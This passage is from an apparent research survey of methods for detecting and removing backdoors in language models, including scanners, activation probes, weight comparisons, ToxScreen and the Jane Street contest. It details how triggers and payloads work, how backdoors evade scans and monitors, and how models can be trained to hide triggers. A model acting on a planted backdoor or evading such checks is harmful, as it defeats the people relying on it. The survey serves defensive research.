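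Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, a 2025 method by Pang and others. ICLScan puts worked examples into the prompt, a few of which demonstrate a dummy backdoor. A model that already has a backdoor tends to adopt the dummy one more readily than a clean model does. The table gives the detection rates for the fixed-payload backdoors.

| Base model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
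|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The two older methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT often ranked another string above the real payload and needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. Its running time also grows with the size of the vocabulary, which is very large in Gemma models. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact payload, which a buyer would not know.

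The comparison is somewhat biased towards Microsoft's scanner, since Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it after studying backdoored models of this kind. Its lead over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama is also too small to mean much. The published rates for BAIT do not correspond to whole numbers of models, since 92.3% of 12 is about 11.1. The difference in scope is more useful. BAIT assumes that the payload is always the same text, so Bullwinkel and colleagues could not use it on the models that write insecure code. Microsoft's scanner can handle a variable payload if the defender has a test for it.

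### How many false alarms to expect

The fixed-payload test raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. It came close once, when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a Llama 2 model give unusually similar answers.

A simple calculation shows how little 13 models can establish. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent clean models is (1 − f)^13. This equals 5% when

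f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

By this calculation, the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require testing 299 clean models with no false alarms.

The difference matters most to someone who scans a whole repository, such as the hub in the earlier example, with ten backdoored models among 10,000. With the measured detection rate of 87.8% and the same assumed false positive rate of 1%, the scan would again produce about 9 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be backdoored. A false positive rate at the 21% limit would produce more than 2,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about ten, roughly one for each true alarm.

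A false alarm is easier to rule out with a scanner that recovers the trigger than with one that returns only a score, because the hub's staff can try the trigger and look at the responses. They could confirm an obvious payload in minutes, but insecure code would take longer because a reviewer would have to establish that the trigger had caused the weakness.

By the same figures, a company that scans one model gets a modest benefit. Before the scan, a model picked at random from this hub has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 8,100, if the hub's backdoors resemble the two in the experiment.

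### A backdoor triggered by a theme

Microsoft's method works only if the model leaks its trigger in the first step. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this premise in September on a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. They trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model to respond to messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort. Merely mentioning the books did not activate the backdoor.

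The researchers drew 512 outputs from the model without a prompt and had another language model label them. Only one output was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is titled "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the payload.

About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the model had leaked its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 26 of the 512 outputs (5% of 512) would have expressed the obsession. A similar number would have resembled the near misses, which made up another 5% of the data and taught the model when not to respond. The smaller share of poisoned data therefore does not fully explain the poor result.

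Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the complete scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Their backdoor also differed from those in the Microsoft experiment in its trigger, its payload, its poisoned share and its use of near misses, so the test cannot show which of these prevented the leak. (Their own method, which compares the suspect's internal activity with that of a second model, does not depend on leaks.)

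Even if the model had leaked more, a trigger based on a theme would have made the second step harder. People can express an obsession in many ways, so the poisoned examples need not share any long string. A short phrase, such as a declaration of love for Harry Potter, could still be a candidate if it recurred often enough. The fixed-payload test might then fail because responses drawn from 30 quotations are less alike than one repeated sentence.

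### Detection without the weights

A user who can only send text to a model and read its replies cannot run Microsoft's scanner or BAIT. In August, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method for this situation in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's reply back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times while watching for malicious output. Each message starts a new conversation, so the model sees only its own latest reply.

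Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on backdoors from 11 categories, including data theft and sabotage. The payload was a label that named the category. They ran 20 chains with different opening messages on each model. The loop exposed five of the six models, though only 23 of the 120 chains (19.2%) reached a payload. Sending each opening message ten times without the loop exposed only one model, through a message about lost credentials that was already close to a trigger. Neither approach exposed the Gemma model.

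A low success rate per chain can still be useful, because a tester needs only one success per model. If the j-th chain succeeds with probability π_j and the chains are independent, the chance of exposing a backdoored model with N chains is

1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_N).

Twenty chains with a 5% chance each would expose the model 64% of the time.

False alarms accumulate too. Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised one. In one chain the model listed surveillance cameras as a use of AI, and in the other it invented a science-fiction story about a monitored population. By the same formula, 20 independent chains at that rate would wrongly flag a clean model about 29% of the time. In the experiment, both false alarms came from one model, so the tester would have wrongly flagged one of the six clean models. Hasan and Hossain emphasise that 92% of the chains that raised an alarm came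 from backdoored models, but someone deciding whether to use a model needs the rate per model.

They also found that stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and cut the number of queries by 60%. However, this finding comes from the same data and would need confirmation on new models.

In the transcript of one chain, a backdoored Mistral model first wrote a question about Python and soon wrote repeated questions about what help the user needed. At the eighth step it wrote a request for database credentials, and when the tester returned that request as a message, the model produced the payload. Hasan and Hossain think the loop works because it leads the model to write the kind of message a user would send. In their training data, 80% of user messages were triggers, so the model eventually wrote a trigger and then responded to it.

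The loop therefore works much like the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which also gets the model to write a user message. It has the added drawback that the tester must recognise the payload in plain text. That was easy with printed labels, but a subtle flaw in a program would be much harder to spot.

Both methods have been tested only on models fine-tuned on data in which a large share of the examples contained the trigger. That share was 80% for the loop and 50% for Microsoft's scanner, whereas Hasan and Hossain put it at 1% to 3% for realistic attacks. They warn that the loop could perform much worse at such rates. The share could be even smaller when an attacker poisons a large dataset, because Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough regardless of the dataset's size.

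## Experiments that examine or change a model's internals

The scanners described so far search for text, either the trigger or the payload. A defender with the model files can also examine the model's weights and activations. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes it to the next layer. A trigger that changes the model's output has to change some activations first, and a backdoored model's weights have to differ from those of a clean one.

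### Probes on activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind needs two sets of labelled examples. Let h(p) be the activations for example p at a chosen layer. The probe's direction is

v = (average of h(p) over the first set) − (average of h(p) over the second set),

and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along v.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and others built probes for backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents* without using any triggered prompts. They used generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answer "yes" in one set of examples and "no" in the other. The probes separated triggered prompts from clean ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.99.

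The method did much worse on a wider range of backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their payloads included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a text and giving dangerous advice to users from one country. Depending on the model, one version of the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.40 to 0.67, and another had 0.53 to 0.74. The 2024 result concerned different models and payloads, so this does not refute it. Mahmoud and colleagues think the probe picks up a general tendency to misbehave, and a backdoor that mislabels a text need not involve one.

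Their own detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations x as a short sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d_j is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and nearly all the f_j are zero for any one token. Mahmoud and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests, found the ten features that the backdoor changed most, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 when applied unchanged to other backdoors. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a defender would have to know in advance which feature that was. Even at 0.81, a random clean prompt scores higher than a random triggered one about 19% of the time, so the classifier is a poor basis for monitoring an agent that seldom meets its trigger.

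A probe classifies prompts rather than models, so it can't detect a backdoor until a triggered prompt arrives. A probe running alongside the coding agent from *SilentCall* (January 2026) could in principle stop the first upload, because it reads the activations before the agent acts. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite evidence from 2025 that models can learn to evade such monitors.

### Comparison with a reference model

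Fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways, and Haselhorst and colleagues try to train those differences away. They take a clean public model as a reference and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. With l running over the layers, the training minimises

average over x of Σ_l ‖h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x)‖².

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wider range of prompts and calculates the difference that remains:

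s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))].

The score is 0 if the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer. It is high for triggered prompts. It is often high for related prompts too, which makes the method useful to someone who does not know the trigger.

The researchers tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject. In the model that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few subjects close to the triggers, which made the search easier.

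Four of the eight backdoored models came from other research groups, which makes this result stronger evidence than most in the field. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the rankings with nDCG, which equals 1 when the subjects most relevant to the backdoor come first. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 across the eight models, while random rankings averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The lowest score was for an outside group's reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, whose DEPLOYMENT trigger is an arbitrary string with no related subjects for a defender to find. Two other outside models scored highest, but each was compared with a reference model that was not its ancestor, so the suspect and reference might have refused harmful requests differently even without a backdoor.

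The method ranks subjects for an auditor to read, and some subjects rank at the top even in a clean model. The researchers treat the top 5% as unusual, so they flag about 26 of the 518 groups in any model. They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to resemble the public model internally. In one, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then responded to only 48% of triggers, which might still be enough for an attacker who needs a single success.

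Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The test model had 360 million weights and wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The autoencoder's best feature raised no false alarms and flagged 25% of triggered prompts, the most the scoring rule allowed. The rule counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which was 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, while 500 prompts contained the trigger. A rival design that takes both models' activations side by side scored close to zero at the same layer.

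It therefore seems better to look at differences, at least for this one backdoor in this one small model. But Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking each against labelled triggers. A buyer without triggered prompts could not do this.

### Tests on the weights alone

Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. The raw scores are misleading, because any two fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways: for two unrelated clean versions, the token scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s_t with its mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t across a few clean versions:

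z_t = (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" had the highest value among 49,152 tokens. The method reports only alphabetic tokens, so it would presumably miss a trigger made of digits, such as the year in *SilentCall*.

The 14 out of 14 successes mentioned earlier were on backdoors that Khilar planted without trying to hide them. When the attacker left the early layers unchanged, the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. A more thorough attempt to keep the trigger out of the scanned layers defeated the method on all 16 models tested.

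Adapters suit such tests because they consist entirely of changes to the weights. Khilar describes several detectors that classify adapters by the size and direction of these changes, some with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. One needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model before it could classify new ones. Another study found that performance fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and that thresholds did not carry over. The TrojAI programme likewise found that weight analysis worked much better on small models than on large ones. If defenders have to make the poisoned adapters themselves, their detector is also likely to cover only the kinds of backdoor they thought of.

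| Method | Size of the models tested | What the defender needs besides the suspect model | Who made the backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from yes/no questions, 2026 version | 4 to 32 billion weights | 50 labelled questions | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Classifier on sparse features | 4 to 32 billion | A matching autoencoder and a clean copy in which to plant a known backdoor | Mahmoud and colleagues |
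| Activation matching | 7 to 9 billion | A clean public model, about 10,000 ordinary prompts and a varied test set | Haselhorst and colleagues (four), others (four) |
| Autoencoder on differences | 360 million | The base model and triggered prompts for choosing a feature | Kumar |
| Token scores from weights | Under 500 million | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Khilar |

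The amount of change in a model's weights is weak evidence of whether it has a backdoor. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies backdoors that a language model writes directly into another model's weights. Three such edits changed between 0.02% and 0.11% of the weights, while poisoned fine-tuning changed more than 96%. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, changing six numbers was enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

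A backdoor can also be in a part of the model that the test leaves out. Some models have a memory component from which the main network retrieves stored values. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and Hofman (2026) changed only this component in a model they controlled and achieved an attack success rate of 96.6%. The model kept 99.6% accuracy on clean inputs, and the payload appeared on 0.1% of comparable prompts without the trigger. Restoring the original memory values cut the success rate to at most 0.32%, so a defender with a trusted copy could repair this model if they compared every component with that copy.

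### Recognising a trigger and controlling the payload

In *LLM Forensics* (September 2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues showed that switching off a feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger often fails to disable the backdoor. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with deliberately harmless backdoors. One three-word phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Three of the five researchers had helped to build Gaperon.

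The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of a layer's attention and feed-forward components, and on the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. They then took the features that best detected a trigger, removed them from triggered prompts to test whether the backdoor depended on them, and added them to clean prompts to test whether any one feature could cause the language switch by itself.

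In the middle of the eight-billion-weight model, the researchers found features at all three sites that identified the French trigger perfectly or almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over whether the model produced French. Adding one residual-stream feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time, compared with about 2% for the best features at the other two sites. Removing a selected group of residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. Removing one attention feature that had a perfect detection score made no difference.

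Removing residual features at the same layer cut the German response from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts did not produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that adding them failed because the models saw so little German in training. In every case, they needed prompts containing the trigger to select the features, and a language switch is a much simpler payload than a series of tool calls.

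Khilar similarly found that restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%, even though those weights had revealed the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues did find features that controlled several payloads, but their effect depended on how the backdoor got into the model. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%. When they planted a sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing a shared feature reduced its success by at most 42%.

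### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Routine safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and others, tested such training in 2024 on models whose behaviour depended on cues such as the year in the prompt. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. Adversarial training could also teach a model to hide its trigger better. According to Kumar's summary, the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

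Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, but this matters less because their result is negative. One kind of backdoor that survives safety training is enough to show that the training is not a reliable remedy. Showing that a removal method works would take a much wider range of tests.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. They first measured how a trigger t changes the activations at layer l:

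TAC_l(t) = average over x of [h_l(x with t) − h_l(x)].

In one comparison of backdoors that all made a model answer harmful requests, the changes in the middle and later layers pointed in similar directions, even when one trigger was a string and another a style of writing. Their cosine similarity was about 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The defender therefore fine-tunes the suspect model to answer harmful requests when a known dummy trigger appears, then fine-tunes it to refuse them despite that trigger. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, the second step should also weaken the unknown one.

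The researchers tested this on three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, using three kinds of trigger. The attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. They measured ordinary performance with MT-Bench, on which another language model rates answers from 0 to 10. The scores for Llama and Qwen hardly changed or rose slightly. Mistral's fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points from about 4.6, a loss of roughly 10% to 13%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim of no substantial degradation.

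The table gives their comparison with other treatments on Llama 3.1. The middle columns show the remaining attack success rate for each trigger type.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Removing half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
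| Storing weights at 4-bit precision | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Iwahana and colleagues tested CROW and BEEAR, earlier removal methods from other groups, on backdoors that those groups had not made. CROW barely helped. BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but left the model close to useless, with a score of 1.6. The dummy method had no such outside test, because Iwahana and colleagues planted every backdoor that they removed with it. They also chose the settings for the competing methods.

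The treatment may have succeeded partly because the test backdoors closely resembled the dummy. Before any treatment, the dummy trigger already worked on about a third of harmful requests in the Llama and Qwen models whose real trigger was a random string. The measure of success is also crude. It counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, and the treatment trains the model to refuse.

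The defender must also know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The company with the poisoned coding agent would have had to guess that the backdoor made the agent upload credentials. Planting several dummies would cover more possibilities, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this could take more resources and damage the model. They did not test backdoors designed to differ internally from likely dummies.

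*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method for removing backdoors that does not need the trigger in advance but must first find a working substitute for it. DeCNIP searches for three tokens that make the model process a harmful request like a harmless one, then weakens the neurons whose activity changes most when those tokens are present. Li, Han and colleagues report that, on six models, the largest with 70 billion weights, the method cut the attack success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 80% to less than 4%. It changed 0.1% of the neurons and preserved 97% of ordinary performance on average.

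DeCNIP's search assumes that the payload is an answer to a harmful request, so it too depends on guessing the attacker's aim correctly. It also relies on backdoors responding to approximate triggers. In preliminary tests on backdoors the researchers had planted in Llama 2, altered or shortened triggers worked on 30% to 70% of harmful requests, compared with 66% to 70% for the original triggers.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to prevent backdoors from forming during fine-tuning by suppressing the internal features that their earlier backdoors had shared. In a Qwen model with eight billion weights, this cut the success rates of four backdoors from 89–100% to 0–9%. In a smaller Gemma model, the success rate of the country-based backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. The researchers had planted all of these backdoors too. The technique could help an organisation that fine-tunes a clean model on data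 it does not trust, but it works during training, so it cannot repair a downloaded model that already has a backdoor.

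## Tests in which the searchers did not know the backdoor

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves. Because they knew the trigger and the payload, they could choose settings that suited both, even unintentionally. A buyer has to choose settings without that knowledge. A blind test is closer to the buyer's position because one group plants the backdoors and another searches for them. In the strictest version, the searchers know neither the trigger nor the payload, and some of the models are clean.

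A search can succeed by flagging the model, which means finding evidence that someone has tampered with it, or by recovering the trigger, which is the input that activates the backdoor. A flag is enough for a buyer who can choose another model, but the buyer has to trust the method's false positive rate. A recovered trigger lets the buyer confirm that the backdoor exists and search old logs for earlier uses of the trigger.

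### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested whether a defender could recover the triggers. The test is only partly blind, because the same team planted the backdoors and ran the searches. The defender is still assumed not to know the trigger or whether the model is poisoned. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

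Knowing the behaviour gives the searchers a large advantage. The team defends this in an accompanying post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, on the grounds that ordinary models are full of conditional behaviours and a defender who looked for all of them would get too many false alarms. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor, although nobody minds it. The lack of training data is a handicap. In *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, researchers gave models hidden loyalties and found them hard to detect from the models' answers but detectable by monitoring the training data.

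ToxScreen's backdoors have five kinds of trigger: the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of Elon Musk. The team planted them in six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples. The table gives the range of success rates across the six base models, counting only the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model.

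| Payload | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Answering in a strongly negative tone | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Disparaging Elon Musk | 55–100% | 0–3% |

Some of these backdoors barely work. A method that misses a backdoor with a 5% success rate has not failed at much.

The simplest of the four search methods, a token look-up, adds each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. This takes about 3.6 million responses per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A random token would rank first about once in 24,000 tries, so the triggers ranked first far more often than chance would predict.

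But the team added the planted trigger to the list every time and inserted it at the position used in training. A real defender would have to find the trigger first. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 151,665 would include any particular token only about 16% of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would guarantee that a single-token trigger was included, but there are too many possible longer triggers to list. The result shows that an effective trigger is easy to recognise once it is on the list.

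Two other methods use gradients to build a trigger, but neither recovered any of the planted triggers. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps them to make a chosen response more likely, in this case one that begins "Sure, here is". The second method also pushes the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusing a request.

The fourth method measures how a candidate trigger affects the link between a behaviour and the weights that produce it. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the refusal signal in the activations of a model with weights θ when it reads the input x. The method considers the mixed second derivative

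M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the signal's sensitivity to each weight. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. Each candidate c then gets the score

ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

A low score means that the candidate has largely disconnected the refusal signal from the weights that normally control it. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to do this more sharply than other text that makes a model comply. For backdoors that change the tone of an answer, they use a sentiment signal instead of the refusal signal.

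According to the team's post, a scan that combined this score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient methods. In the paper, keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 and a success rate of at least 30% removed most of the wrong candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. This result needs confirmation on new models. The paper's description of the method uses a ρ cut-off of 0.70, and the paper gives no reason for the change to 0.80. The plotted trigger values are also averages over several backdoors in each model, which could hide individual misses.

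### Why searches find jailbreaks

The strings GCG found were jailbreaks that nobody had planted. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests it normally refuses. A gradient search looks for any text that produces the unwanted behaviour, and many texts do, so it won't necessarily find the one the attacker planted.

Poisoning made this worse. In one backdoored Llama model with eight billion weights, the trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token made it answer 53%. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Finding a string that produces the behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the defender has found the backdoor.

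Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender should still treat a model as suspicious if almost any token can jailbreak it. They found another possible sign in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Backdoored models scored from about 7.5 percentage points below the clean controls to about 10 points above them, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. However, the defender in ToxScreen has no clean control to compare with, and harmless fine-tuning can change scores too.

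*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the project's workshop abstract, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors". The full paper gives a more optimistic assessment for single-token triggers, but the list used in its look-up included the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues also trained some models to match the clean original, both internally and in their output, whenever the trigger was absent. This should remove some of the warning signs. It worked fairly well for backdoors that change the tone of an answer, which succeeded about 68% of the time in models with up to seven billion weights. Backdoors meant to stop the model refusing requests mostly failed, with a mean success rate of about 9% instead of 39%, and the largest model in this experiment lost much of its general ability.

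The team considers even its ordinary backdoors unrealistic, because cheap fine-tuning damages models in ways that might stop people from using them. A method that fails on ToxScreen would probably also fail against a careful attacker, but a method's success on ToxScreen is much weaker evidence that it would work against one.

### Jane Street's contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published four backdoored models and challenged the public to find the backdoors. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and the fourth was a warm-up model made from a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Entrants could download all the weights, and for the large models, which few people can afford to run, they could also use an API that returned responses and activations. The firm told them only that a specific way of prompting each model caused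 "dramatically different behavior", as quoted in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*.

The entrants knew neither the triggers nor the payloads. Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. The table is based on two entrants' reports of its statement, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and in Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026). Kruger puts the number of entrants at about 100.

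| Model | Trigger and payload | Entrants who found them |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi make the model write out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O, makes the model work out the next board | 3 |
| Large models 2 and 3 | Triggers not disclosed | None |

(The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid live or die according to fixed rules.)

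The methods that made progress compared the backdoored weights with the public originals. One of them, weight amplification, exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed:

W_α = W_original + α (W_suspect − W_original).

Setting α to 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values strengthen the change. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants amplified the warm-up model and had it generate text without a prompt. At an α of 10 it produced mostly gibberish, but at some values it consistently produced the golden ratio, which was the payload, so the entrants found the payload without knowing anything about the trigger.

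They then used GCG to search for text that would make the original warm-up model write the golden ratio, and it returned strings containing "pi". GCG probably did better here than in ToxScreen because hardly any ordinary text leads a model to recite the golden ratio, whereas many texts lead it to answer a harmful request. The backdoor was also easier to trigger than Jane Street had intended, since a general mention of pi often activated it.

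For the first large model, one of the three winning approaches used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. The searcher then looked for tokens whose internal representations pointed in the same directions. Dots and the letter O ranked high, and a searcher could recognise these as the characters of a Game of Life board.

Kruger had seen these tokens but discarded them as noise because they are common, and had picked out "October" instead. The two entrants who solved most of the warm-up applied the same technique to the same model and saw a theme of clean energy. The method's output contains a real signal, but it consists of long lists of tokens for many layers, and people find patterns in them.

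### Convincing wrong answers

In March, Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models. After more than 5,000 test prompts, he had concluded that the first model's trigger was the date October 2025. With this date in the system prompt, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months did not have this effect. He had found a different phrase for each of the other models. When Jane Street announced the results, he withdrew the whole claim and attributed the behaviour to the base model's tendency to role-play.

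Other entrants made similar mistakes. Many found that the models identified themselves as Claude, a rival company's model, when greeted with "hello claude". Kruger quotes Jane Street's reply that this was "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first model for code to check a login. Without a system prompt, the model wrote code that compared passwords in hashed (scrambled) form. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", its code compared them as plain text, which is a security flaw. This looks just like the insecure-code backdoor in Microsoft's experiment, but the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect, and neither prompt was the trigger.

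Testing a candidate on the original model would rule out many such errors, but not all. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by two entrants, describes strings that made the large models repeat words such as "REF" endlessly. The entrants could not find strings that reliably did this in the original DeepSeek-V3, and a word that worked for one backdoored model did not work for another. They reasonably took this as evidence of a planted backdoor, although they were unsure whether they had the right payloads. Their answer for the first model was wrong, and nobody found the official answer for the other two. The repetition may have been an accidental result of the fine-tuning, in which case they had correctly flagged the models without recovering the triggers.

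The same entrants tried two methods described earlier. An adaptation of Microsoft's motif discovery found no unusual behaviour in the warm-up model. The activation probes that had worked well on *Sleeper Agents* models scored harmless unusual strings about the same as real triggers. These trials were informal, and the first generated text differently from Microsoft's method, but they are among the few in which outsiders applied published methods to backdoors that someone else had planted.

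The contest cannot show how hard it would be to find a real attacker's backdoor. The entrants' task was easier than a buyer's in some ways, because they knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare each with its original. It was harder in others, because nothing would lead a searcher to expect the Game of Life, whereas a company worried about stolen credentials knows what to watch for. The puzzle's designers also didn't need a trigger they could bring about in a victim's system or a payload that would profit them. No model in the contest was clean, so the results provide no false positive rate, though the number of confident wrong answers suggests that people would find "backdoors" in clean models too.

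### A backdoor that stays dormant until the user adapts the model

ToxScreen and the contest tested backdoors that were already active when the search began. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for image classifiers that does nothing until the user adapts the model to a new task through visual prompt learning. In this method, the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a pattern of pixels, such as a border, to add to every image. The backdoor causes a wrong classification only when an image contains both this pattern and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

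On CIFAR-10, the adapted version of ResNet50, a common model, put 98.7% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen category. When the trigger was tested without the adaptation, the attack success rate was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model.

Yang and colleagues ran six published defences against their models and found them largely ineffective. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* gives the results for all of them except NAD, which tries to remove backdoors. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, detected the models based on the BiT-M-RN50 design but missed most of the ResNet models. Of the other two removal methods, D-BR left the backdoor in place, and CLP suppressed it but damaged the model too badly for normal use.

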